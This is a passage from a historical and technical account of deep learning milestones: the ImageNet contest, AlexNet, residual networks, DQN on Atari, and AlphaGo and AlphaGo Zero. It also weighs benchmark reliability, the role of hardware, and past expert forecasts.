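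The main vision conference of 2009 gave ImageNet only a poster session. To attract more interest, Li's team started an annual contest in 2010, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. Programs had to label at least 100,000 test images and were scored on top-5 error. The winners in 2010 and 2011 used hand-designed features and support vector machines, and their error rates were 28.2% and 25.8%. Li began to wonder whether her critics had been right.

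### How AlexNet worked

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the neural network now known as AlexNet in the ImageNet competition. Its top-5 error was 16.4%, or 15.3% when they also trained it on additional ImageNet pictures. The runner-up, which used hand-designed features, had an error of 26.2%. With the same training data, AlexNet made 37% fewer errors than the runner-up, a little less than the "almost halved" of its creators' later account. Comparisons between the two usually use the 15.3% figure.

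AlexNet is a convolutional network, the type LeCun had used to read cheques. Its basic part is a filter, a small grid of weights that slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the results. In a row of pixels with brightness 10, 10, 80, 80, 80, 10, a filter with the weights −1 and +1 subtracts each pixel from the one to its right and produces 0, 70, 0, 0, −70. The 70 marks a change from dark to light. AlexNet's filters work the same way in two dimensions and three colours, but training sets their weights.

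The rectified linear unit comes next. It turns negative numbers into zero, so the row becomes 0, 70, 0, 0, 0. Older networks used smooth curves such as tanh, which flatten out for large inputs. Where the curve is flat, changing the weights hardly affects the output, so gradient descent learns slowly. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, once with tanh and once with rectified units. The version with rectified units reached 25% error on the training images six times faster.

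Pooling then summarises neighbouring outputs. AlexNet keeps the largest value in each window of three and moves the window two steps at a time, which reduces 0, 70, 0, 0, 0 to 70, 0. An edge one pixel further left would give the same result. Pooling therefore makes the network less sensitive to an object's exact position and leaves later layers with fewer numbers to process.

The whole network has eight layers with weights:

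1. The input is an image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers.
2. The first convolutional layer applies 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels, moving four pixels at a time.
3. Four more convolutional layers, with 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters, combine the outputs of the layers before them. Pooling follows the first, second and fifth layers.
4. Two layers of 4,096 units follow, in which every unit has a connection to every output of the layer before.
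5. The last layer has 1,000 outputs, one per category, and a formula converts them into probabilities that add up to 1.

Reusing each filter across the image greatly reduces the number of weights. The first layer has 96 filters of 11 × 11 × 3 weights each, or about 35,000 in total. It would need 38 billion if each of its 253,440 units had a separate weight for every input number. The convolutional layers hold only a small part of AlexNet's 60 million weights, but removing any one of them made the results worse.

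A network of this size can memorise its training images instead of learning what the categories look like, which is called overfitting. Picking one category out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels provide about 12 million bits to set 60 million weights. One of the team's two main remedies was data augmentation, which makes altered copies of each training image that keep the same label. They shrank the images to 256 × 256 pixels, cut out random squares of 224 × 224 and flipped some of them left to right, which gives 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions of every picture. They also varied the colours slightly, which lowered the error rate of the network's first guess by more than one percentage point.

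The other remedy, dropout, switches off each unit in the two 4,096-unit layers with a probability of one half every time the network sees a training image. No unit can then rely on particular other units, so each has to learn something useful in combination with many different sets of them. At test time all the units are on, and the network halves their outputs to compensate. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed, but without it the network overfitted badly.

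The team trained AlexNet on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics processors in five to six days. Each processor had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so each held half the filters, and the two exchanged results only at certain layers. A version trained on one processor had a top-5 error 1.2 percentage points higher. It had about the same number of weights but half as many filters in every convolutional layer except the last.

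Few of these ideas were new in 2012. LeCun's 1998 network had seven layers and a broadly similar design, but only 60,000 weights, a thousandth as many as AlexNet. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the AlexNet team recalled that a leading vision conference had once rejected a paper by LeCun on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The original paper had predicted that faster processors and bigger datasets alone would improve the results.

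### Whether the result carried over

Krizhevsky presented the results in Florence in October 2012, and LeCun stood up to call them a turning point for computer vision. Google bought the team's newly formed company within months. But researchers at the contest's workshop had disagreed about how much the result meant. Naming the main object in a photograph is easier than finding every object in a cluttered scene, and PASCAL VOC had far too few labelled images to train a network like AlexNet.

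R-CNN got around the shortage by training in two stages. Girshick and colleagues first trained a copy of AlexNet on ImageNet, then continued training it on the small PASCAL set, a step known as fine-tuning that added 8 percentage points of mAP. For each new image, an existing program proposes about 2,000 regions that might contain an object. R-CNN stretches or squeezes each region to the network's input size and runs the network on it to get 4,096 numbers. A support vector machine for each category then uses those numbers to score the region. Finally, R-CNN discards regions that overlap too much with a higher-scoring one.

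R-CNN had a mAP of 53.7%, against 35.1% for an older system that used the same region proposals with SIFT features. R-CNN also adjusted the edges of its boxes, but it still reached 50.2% without this step, so most of the gain came from the learned features. But a neural network alone did not guarantee success. Most of the 2013 ImageNet detection contest entries later compared with R-CNN used convolutional networks, and the winner had a mAP of only 22.6%, while R-CNN reached 31.4% on the same test.

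The field switched methods quickly. Sze, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks*, count 4 ImageNet entries that used graphics processors in 2012 and 110, out of 123, in 2014.

### Deeper networks and residual connections

After 2012 the winning networks grew deeper. GoogLeNet, Google's winning entry of 2014, and the runner-up, VGG from Oxford, both had around twenty layers. But simply adding more layers eventually made networks worse. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared ordinary convolutional networks of 18 and 34 layers trained on ImageNet. The deeper network's first guess was wrong 28.5% of the time, against 27.9% for the shallower one.

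The deeper network also did worse on the images it had trained on, so overfitting was not the cause. This is odd, because a 34-layer network can in principle always match an 18-layer one by copying its layers and using the other 16 to pass their input on unchanged. Gradient descent did not find this solution or anything as good. The team at Microsoft Research checked that the gradients were not shrinking to nothing on their way back through the layers, which is the usual cause of such failures, and left the real cause for future work.

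Their remedy was to add a connection that skips over a few layers and carries their input forward:

y = F(x) + x

Here x is the input to a block of two or three layers, F(x) is what these layers compute and y is the block's output. If the block should leave its input unchanged, training only has to push its weights towards zero, which makes F(x) zero and y equal to x. An ordinary block would have to learn weights that reproduce x exactly. If the input is 5 and the ideal output is 5.2, a residual block has to learn only the difference of 0.2. The extra connection has no weights and requires one addition.

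With these connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, while the 18-layer network's barely changed, at 27.9%. The team could then build networks with 152 layers. A combination of several such networks won the 2015 contest with a top-5 error of 3.57%. A single network had a top-5 error of 4.49% on the public validation images, according to *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025).

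AlexNet's success came mostly from scale, but residual connections were algorithmic progress. The 152-layer network that used them made fewer mistakes than the largest VGG network, with 11.3 billion multiplications per image instead of 19.6 billion.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall in errors since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC, hand-designed features | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | Xerox, hand-designed features | 25.8% | 9% |
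| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | Residual network | 3.6% | 47% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 37% over two years |

The figures up to 2014 are for systems that trained only on the data provided. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the figure for 2017, the year the organisers retired the classification task.

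### The human score of 5.1%

Many accounts of the contest say that machines overtook people in 2015, when the winning error rate fell below the human rate of 5.1%. The human figure comes from one person, Andrej Karpathy, a co-author of the 2014 paper on the contest. He practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images, at about one a minute. For each image he could choose five categories from a scrollable list of all 1,000, with 13 example pictures per category. Karpathy writes that he had to learn a lot about dog breeds for the task.

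A second person practised on only 100 images, labelled 258 and had an error rate of 12.0%. Almost half of these mistakes came from overlooking the right category in the list. The human error rate therefore depends heavily on how long someone has studied the list, and 5.1% is not a fixed limit. On the 204 images that both people labelled, at least one of them was right on all but 2.4%, while GoogLeNet got 4.9% wrong.

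Even as a measure of one person, the figure is imprecise. It comes from about 76 mistakes in 1,500 images, so the margin of error from sampling alone is roughly one percentage point either way. GoogLeNet's error rate on the same images was 6.8%. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated that if the two were equally good, a gap this large in the human's favour would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

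People and machines also failed on different pictures. Confusing similar categories, such as breeds of dog or species of monkey, accounted for 37% of Karpathy's mistakes and 7% of GoogLeNet's. GoogLeNet often missed small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem or a quill in someone's hand, which accounted for about a fifth of its mistakes and none of Karpathy's. It also had trouble with colour filters, drawings and plush toys. The contest had 120 categories of dog, so it gave a lot of weight to knowledge few people have.

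*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), an earlier paper by the team behind residual networks, was the first to report an error below 5.1%. It also stated that the result did not mean machines were better than people at recognising objects in general. Given the evidence from two annotators, the safest conclusion is that by 2015 machines were about as good as a well-prepared person at this test.

### How large the jump of 2012 was

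AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures the 2012 jump in years of progress at the previous year's rate. The best raw error rate fell from 28.2% to 25.8% between 2010 and 2011, a drop of 2.4 points, and then to 16.4% in 2012, a drop of 9.4 points. Dividing 9.4 by 2.4 gives 3.9 years of progress. Subtracting the one year of progress expected anyway leaves about 3 extra years.

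The answer changes with the scale:

| Scale | Change, 2010 to 2011 | Change, 2011 to 2012 | Ratio | Extra years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | about 3 |
| Logarithm of the error (base 2) | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | about 4 |
| 1 / error | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 6.7 | about 6 |

AI Impacts prefers the last two scales, because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is presumably much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. On the logarithmic scale, every halving of the error counts the same. The blogger srconstantin first concluded from accuracy figures that image recognition was slowing down, then switched to the logarithmic scale because accuracy has to flatten out as it nears 100%. Progress on ImageNet then looked like a straight line. AI Impacts was looking for jumps of at least ten years' progress, and none of the three results is that large.

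More seriously, the "earlier rate" rests on just two contests, which are too few to establish the shape of a trend. If the 2011 winner had scored 27.0% instead of 25.8%, the jump on raw error would have been about 8 years instead of 3. The Xerox team that won in 2011 had also entered in 2010, with an error of 33.6%. If its improvement of 7.8 points is the normal rate, AlexNet was hardly ahead of schedule. The organisers also changed the test slightly from year to year, replacing 321 categories in 2011 and swapping another 90 for breeds of dog in 2012.

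Changes in the test do not explain the jump. Krizhevsky and his colleagues also ran a version of AlexNet on the 2010 test images, where its error rate was 17.0%, compared with 28.2% for that year's winner. But in late 2012 nobody could have told from the contest results whether the trend had changed or a single good entry had brought forward a few years of progress.

The contests after AlexNet are better evidence that progress sped up. Winners cut the error by 29%, 43% and 47% in the next three years. If AlexNet had been a one-off jump, we would expect reductions to have fallen back to about the 9% of 2011. Progress on ImageNet almost certainly sped up, but nobody can say by how much, because there is no long record to compare it with, as there is for speech recognition from 1995 on. PASCAL VOC offers some support, since its detection scores had hardly moved for about three years before R-CNN.

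### Whether the gains were real

As with Switchboard, years of tuning on the same ImageNet pictures might have exaggerated the progress. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this by building a new test set of 10,000 images. They took photographs from Flickr that people had uploaded in about the same period as the originals, and gave Mechanical Turk workers the original instructions. Then they ran old and new systems on both sets. The figures are for top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first guess:

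| System | Original images | New images | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (hand-designed features) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| Residual network, 152 layers | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| Highest scorer on the original images | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

All the systems did much worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed almost the same. The later networks lost slightly less than AlexNet. If researchers had been fitting their designs to the old test images, these networks should have lost the most, because they came after more years of tuning. Across all the models, each point of improvement on the old images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones. The 152-layer network's lead over AlexNet grew from 21.8 points to 23.0.

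The comparison with the older methods is less reliable. No public version of the best Fisher vector system existed, so the team wrote its own, which was well below the published accuracy. The accuracy gap between this version and AlexNet in the table is therefore too large, although its accuracy fell about as much on the new images as the networks' did.

Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder, even though they had followed the original procedure closely. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the networks' accuracies returned almost exactly to their old levels. The best network's top-5 error rose from about 4% to about 10% because of small differences in how people had selected the images. This is another reason to distrust the comparison with 5.1%, which applies only to the original images.

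*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected new labels for the validation images and allowed several per picture. Improvements on the original labels still correlated with improvements on the new ones, but the correlation had weakened over time. Some recent models agreed with the new labels more often than the original labels did, so the original labels could no longer rank such models reliably.

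Estimates of the share of wrong labels have also risen. The contest's organisers found 5 in 1,500 test images, or 0.3%. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites an estimate of 5.83%. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) checked the whole validation set and judged about 12% of the labels wrong. They also found that a third of the images show objects from more than one category. Part of the difference may come from the question workers were originally asked, because a worker who only has to confirm one suggested category can easily accept a picture of something similar.

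A network can have an error of only 2.25% on a test with so many wrong labels because a wrong label often names something similar or something else in the picture, so it can still appear among the network's five guesses. Networks could also learn the labellers' habits, since the training labels came from the same procedure. The last few points of improvement before 2017 may therefore have come partly from better imitation of the labellers. Mislabelled pictures are also especially common in tests made from the images that models still get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that at least a third of the labels in one such test, ImageNet-Hard, are wrong.

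None of this casts much doubt on the large gains of 2012 to 2015. Using the corrected labels raises the top-1 accuracy of networks trained on ImageNet by at most 1.2 points, while the 152-layer network beat AlexNet by more than 20 points.

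## Learning to play games, 2013 to 2017

Speech and image recognisers learned from examples labelled with the right answer, but a program learning a game by playing it has only the score, which may change long after the move responsible. TD-Gammon had learned to play backgammon well despite this in 1992, but the same method did less well in chess, checkers and Go. Many researchers decided that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice force a program to try many different positions. Theorists also showed that training a neural network this way could make its weights diverge instead of settling, so most of the field went back to simpler formulas with better guarantees of convergence.

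DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, tried again with deep networks. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) tested a program called DQN (deep Q-network) on seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console popular in the early 1980s. DQN received the screen, the score and a list of possible joystick moves, but no rules or hand-designed features.

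### From screen pixels to a joystick move

DQN repeats the same cycle throughout training:

1. It shrinks the screen to 84 × 84 grey pixels and stacks the last four frames, because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving.
2. A convolutional network turns the stack into one number for each possible action. There are between 4 and 18 actions, depending on the game.
3. The program usually takes the action with the highest number, but sometimes it picks one at random so that it keeps trying new things. The share of random moves falls from 100% to 10% over the first million frames.
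4. It stores the frames before the move, the move, the change in score and the frames afterwards.
5. It draws 32 of these stored experiences at random and adjusts the network's weights to fit them better.

The number for each action, written Q(s, a), estimates the total future reward if the program takes action a in situation s and then plays as well as possible. Later points count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a point ten steps away is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, of a point now.

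Nobody can tell the program the correct value of Q, so the program builds a target from its own next estimate:

target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward for the move, s′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available there. Suppose the network estimates the value of "move left" at 2.0. The program moves left, scores one point, and the best action in the new situation has an estimated value of 3.0. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7, so the error is 1.7, and gradient descent raises the estimate a little. If the move ends the game, the target is r. Points actually scored therefore correct the estimates for the moves just before them, and over many updates the correction spreads to earlier moves.

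The target changes whenever the weights do, so training may never settle. Consecutive frames are also nearly identical, and the program's current behaviour determines what it learns from next. A program that mostly moves left will collect experience mostly from the left side of the screen. In a technique called experience replay, the program trains on random samples from its last million frames, which mixes old and new behaviour and lets it use each experience several times. Researchers had used replay before, but with simpler inputs. Mnih and his colleagues had no proof that training would settle, but it never diverged in their experiments.

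DQN used the same network and settings for all the games, with one exception in Space Invaders. It normally chose a new action only on every fourth frame to save time, but the game's blinking lasers were invisible at that interval, so it used every third frame instead.

### What DQN could and could not play

The human scores in this table are an expert's median scores after about two hours of playing each game. In the last column, random play is 0% and the expert's score is 100%. DeepMind adopted this scale in 2015.

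| Game | Random play | DQN | Human expert | DQN on the human scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

DQN beat the expert at three games and was far behind at three others. Mnih and colleagues attributed the poor results to those games requiring strategies that pay off over a long time. DQN also needed much more practice than the expert. It trained on ten million frames, which is at least 46 hours of play at the console's 60 frames a second.

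The 2015 version, published in *Nature*, played 49 games. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that the system beat earlier learning methods in 43 of them and scored above 75% of a professional games tester's level in more than half. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind the bricks. Switching off experience replay made its scores much worse. It still failed at games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring, so random exploration almost never finds a reward to learn from.

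Progress continued quickly. In March 2016 Miles Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, put the median score across Atari games well above 100% of the human level and the mean at around 600%. The mean isn't very informative, because one game like Breakout can raise it a lot. The mean in the table above is 143%, although DQN lost most of the games. But the median supports his observation that Atari programs were roughly level with people only briefly, around 2014 and 2015. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success on a full set of 57 games to 2020. It also notes that DQN was general only as a method, since a network trained on one game could not play another well.

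### Why Go was harder than chess

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so there are roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible sequences of moves. The same calculation for chess, with about 35 moves per turn and 80 turns, gives about 10¹²³.

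Chess and Go both have far too many possibilities to search completely. In chess, Deep Blue could rely on a scoring formula instead, because a queen is worth more than a pawn almost anywhere on the board. The value of a Go stone depends on whether the group around it will survive, which may not be clear for another hundred moves, and nobody had managed to write a good scoring formula for Go.

From about 2005, programmers got around the problem with Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing it out at random many times. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, Go*, describe four steps:

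1. Starting from the current position, follow the tree of moves examined so far to a position at its edge.
2. From there, play random legal moves for both sides until the game ends. This is called a rollout.
3. Record the win or loss at every position on the path back to the start.
4. Add a new position to the tree and begin again.

If random games after move A end in a win 73% of the time and those after move B only 54%, A is probably better. The program runs most of its random games from promising moves, but it also tries less-explored ones because their percentages are still unreliable. At the end it usually plays the move with the most wins rather than the one with the highest percentage, because 65,000 wins in 100,000 games are better evidence than 7 in 10.

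The method brought quick gains. In August 2009 the program Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top players, on a small 9 × 9 board. In March 2013 Crazy Stone, a program by Rémi Coulom, beat the professional Yoshio Ishida on the full board with a handicap of four stones, which the weaker side places before the game starts. Amateur ranks, called dan at higher levels, are about one handicap stone apart, so they give a rough scale of progress.

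By one estimate, Go programs had been gaining about one stone a year for decades. In mid-2012 the program Zen was rated 5 dan on KGS, an internet Go server, and the best people were probably a little less than five stones stronger. At a stone a year, programs would have caught up in about 2017. But progress then slowed, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged in 2014, and the highest rank of both Zen and Crazy Stone in 2015 was 6 dan. Someone who extrapolated only from 2012 to 2015 would have expected to wait another decade or so. The ratings can easily be off by a stone or two, which matters a great deal over such a short period.

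### How AlphaGo chose its moves

DeepMind's program AlphaGo kept the tree search but used neural networks to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the resulting positions. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes its three stages of training.

The first stage produced a policy network, which takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. It learned to predict the human player's move from about 30 million positions in games between strong amateurs on KGS. On positions it had not trained on, it predicted the move correctly 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best network from another group. A University of Alberta course page lists two such networks from the previous winter, one from DeepMind and one from Edinburgh.

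A program that copies people well can still lose to them, so in the second stage a copy of the network played against earlier versions of itself. Training made it more likely to play moves from games it had won and less likely to play moves from games it had lost. After a day on 50 graphics processors, the new version won more than 80% of its games against the original.

The third stage produced a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. When the team trained it on whole human games, it memorised the results, because neighbouring positions differ by one stone and share the same outcome. Its error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the program play 30 million games against itself and took a single position from each, which changed the error to 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. The value network was the fast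 and accurate scoring formula that Go had lacked. According to a 2012 book on reinforcement learning, quoted by Den Hengst, such methods could "hardly be employed well" for Go without one.

During a game the search tree combines the networks. At each step down the tree, AlphaGo follows the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of earlier searches through that move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P is the policy network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. If the constant of proportionality is 1, a move with Q = 0.30, P = 0.4 and nine visits scores 0.30 + 0.4/10 = 0.34. A move with Q = 0.28, P = 0.2 and one visit scores 0.28 + 0.2/2 = 0.38, so the search tries this second move next, although its average result is lower.

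AlphaGo evaluates a position at the edge of the search tree twice, once with the value network and once with a rollout, and averages the results. If the value network gives +0.2 and the rollout ends in a loss, the position scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.4. AlphaGo then includes that score in the average for each move that led to the position. The rollouts use a much simpler formula than the policy network, which takes 3 milliseconds per move instead of 2 microseconds.

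For the search, the team used the original policy network, which imitated people, instead of the stronger one from self-play. The original network worked better, presumably because people consider a wider range of good moves, while self-play training favours a single best one.

### The matches

In October 2015 AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European Go champion, in London and won all five formal games. Fan Hui won two of their five informal games, which allowed less time per move. AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in Seoul. According to Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, professional commentators at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo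 needed it. A later version called AlphaGo Master won 60 online games in a row against top professionals, and in May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, by three games to none.

AlphaGo improved quickly in the five months between its matches against Fan Hui and Lee. In a later tournament, the version that beat Fan Hui had an Elo rating of 3,144, and the version that beat Lee had a rating of 3,739. Elo ratings are calculated from results between players, and a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

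### What AlphaGo Zero removed

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned from the rules alone. It used no human games, no hand-designed features beyond the positions of the stones, and no rollouts. A single network replaced the separate policy and value networks of earlier AlphaGo versions, and it used residual connections, the design that won the 2015 ImageNet contest.

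The main idea was to use the search as a teacher. The network proposes moves, a search of 1,600 simulations improves on its proposals, and training pulls the network towards what the search preferred. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. Training minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here v is the network's prediction of the result and z the actual result, +1 or −1. For each move, p is the network's probability and π the probability that came out of the search. Suppose there are two moves, the search prefers them 80 to 20, and the network had them at 50 to 50. The second part of the formula is then 0.69. It reaches its minimum of 0.50 when the network also says 80 to 20.

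AlphaGo Zero started with random moves. After three hours its games resembled those of a beginner intent on capturing stones, and after 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. At 72 hours it played that version under the conditions of the Seoul match and won 100 games to 0. It discovered many standard corner sequences and then dropped some of them for new ones, but it learned "ladders", chains of captures that human beginners learn in their first lessons, only late in training.

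The team also trained an identical network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first day of training. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

### What people had forecast

DeepMind's 2016 paper described a win over a professional as a feat that people had believed to be at least a decade away. The phrase spread widely, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, still used a version of it in 2026. The paper cites three references for the claim. Two date from 2000 and 2002, so a decade had already passed since both, and the third is a *Wired* article of May 2014. Oremus (2016), in *A Computer Has Beaten a Human Champion at Go. What Next?*, recounts that *Wired* asked Crazy Stone's creators when a program would beat a top player, that they guessed ten years, and that the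 magazine warned that even this "may prove too optimistic".

Other forecasts were much closer, and Brundage reports two. One came from Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, when Brundage put the question to him at a conference in 2015.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer, extending the trend in playing strength | 2011 | four years | 2015 |
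| Rémi Coulom, author of Crazy Stone | May 2014 | maybe ten years | about 2024 |
| Michael Bowling, games researcher | 2015 | at most five years | 2020 or earlier |

The Lee Sedol match came one year later than Yamashita had forecast and eight years earlier than Coulom had. Bowling was right, but he gave an upper limit, which is easier to get right than a date. As with Switchboard, extending the long-term trend gave a better forecast than the judgement of a leading specialist. But three forecasts are very few, and people remember Yamashita's partly because it was nearly right. Brundage concedes that Yamashita would probably have forecast a later date if he had repeated the exercise in 2015, because progress slowed after 2011.

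Researchers were still surprised. *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) quotes Francesca Rossi of IBM as saying in January 2016 that AI researchers "did not expect this to happen so soon". But nobody had polled experts systematically. Schaeffer and Müller, who wrote the two older references in DeepMind's paper, said in 2014 only that programs would eventually play as well as grand masters, without naming a year. According to Brundage, a group of game AI experts had agreed about a year before the Fan Hui match that a concerted effort by a company such as Google could speed up progress.

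### How much of the jump was hardware

The day before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage published an essay arguing that AlphaGo was less of a leap than it seemed. AlphaGo's largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, while he could find no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors. The smallest version in DeepMind's tests, with a single graphics processor, was rated about 2,200, not far above Crazy Stone's 1,929. More hardware alone raised the same program's rating to well over 3,000, taking it from amateur to professional strength.

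Brundage made similar points about data and staff. AlphaGo learned from a large collection of human games, and between 15 and 20 people worked on it, compared with one or two for a typical Go program. He wrote that comparing AlphaGo with Crazy Stone means comparing what a large team can do on a huge computer with what a small team can do on a small one. Rival programs had also begun to improve quickly with neural networks. Facebook's darkfmcts3 gained two or three ranks in a few months to reach 5 dan, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016.

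One reply is that the networks beat older programs even without search, and Brundage himself says so. But this confuses two versions of AlphaGo. Silver and colleagues removed parts of the program and measured what was left, on one machine with five seconds per move:

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo, complete | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without rollouts | 2,177 |
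| Crazy Stone | 1,929 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |
| Search and rollouts, neither network | 1,457 |
| Pachi | 1,298 |

The version without rollouts beat every older program, but it still searched. With no search at all, the policy network was stronger than Pachi, the best open-source program, but weaker than Crazy Stone. An earlier network had won 11% of its games against Pachi, and AlphaGo's self-play network won 85%.

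The table also weakens the hardware argument. Removing both networks from AlphaGo lowered its rating by more than 1,400 points on the same machine, while going from 8 graphics processors to 176 raised the complete program only from 2,890 to 3,140. Most of the hardware gain that Brundage described therefore came from the first few graphics processors, not the giant cluster. Crazy Stone had no neural networks to run on such chips, so it is hard to separate better hardware from better methods when comparing it with AlphaGo.

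AlphaGo Zero provides cleaner evidence that computing power during play was not the main reason for AlphaGo's strength. It beat the version that played Lee Sedol 100–0, using 4 of Google's specialised chips against 48. Okun reported from the Ke Jie match that the version playing there needed a tenth of the computation of the one that played Lee. Silver and colleagues also compared network designs on the same training data and found that residual connections added over 600 rating points and merging the two networks added around 600 more. Human data turned out to be unnecessary, so that part of Brundage's argument fails too, though he had said that success with self-play alone would impress him more.

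Training AlphaGo Zero, however, took a lot of computing power. It played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days, at about 0.4 seconds a move. At 150 moves per game, playing them one after another would have taken more than nine years, so over a thousand games must have been running at once. The team was also as large as before. AlphaGo Zero replaced human data and some of the hardware used during play with better algorithms and a very large amount of training, which few groups outside a company like Google could have paid for. Brundage was right that effort and money made the result come sooner, but he gave too little credit to the new methods.

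### Thirty years across the human range

Go programs took at least thirty years to get from beating human beginners to beating the best players. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first program to 1968 and estimates that programs had overtaken beginners by 1987, though early records are poor. She estimates that they overtook the best players in 2017 rather than 2016, because the October 2017 version of AlphaGo won 89% of its games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, and so was almost certainly stronger than he was.

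The last part took much less time. The best Go programs on sale in 2015 played at the level of strong amateurs, and two years later no person could compete with AlphaGo. Professionals' ratings are close together, so a program improving by several hundred points a year passes all of them quickly. Programs' ratings had been rising since the 1980s, but someone who followed only the matches against champions would have seen decades of failure and then a sudden win.

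## What researchers had forecast, and why they were surprised

Few researchers wrote down what they expected before the gains of the 2010s, so most accounts of their surprise rely on memory. Speech recognition is the main exception. Every six years since 1997, researchers at a specialist workshop have answered a survey that lists possible developments and asks in which year each will happen, with "never" as an option. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2016) reports the first four rounds. The two most relevant developments on the list are that machines transcribe speech as accurately as the average human transcriber, and that most recognisers no longer use the hidden Markov model.

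| Survey | People answering | Human-level transcription: median year | "Never" | End of hidden Markov models: median year | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2020 | 9% | – | – |
| 2003 | 105 | 2030 | 19% | 2040 | 41% |
| 2009 | 127 | 2035 | 19% | 2033 | 29% |
| 2015 | 61 | 2030 | 4% | 2025 | 9% |

In 2009, the year of the first good results from deep networks, the speech specialists' median forecast put human-level transcription 26 years away, and almost one in five said it would never come. Microsoft announced human parity on Switchboard seven years later. The specialists had grown more pessimistic between 1997 and 2009. For the twelve statements that appeared in every survey, the median date was 13 years away in 1997, 17 in 2003 and 19 in 2009, before falling to 10 in 2015. The 1997 answers were so negative that the attendees agreed not to publish them, for fear of how funding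 agencies would react.

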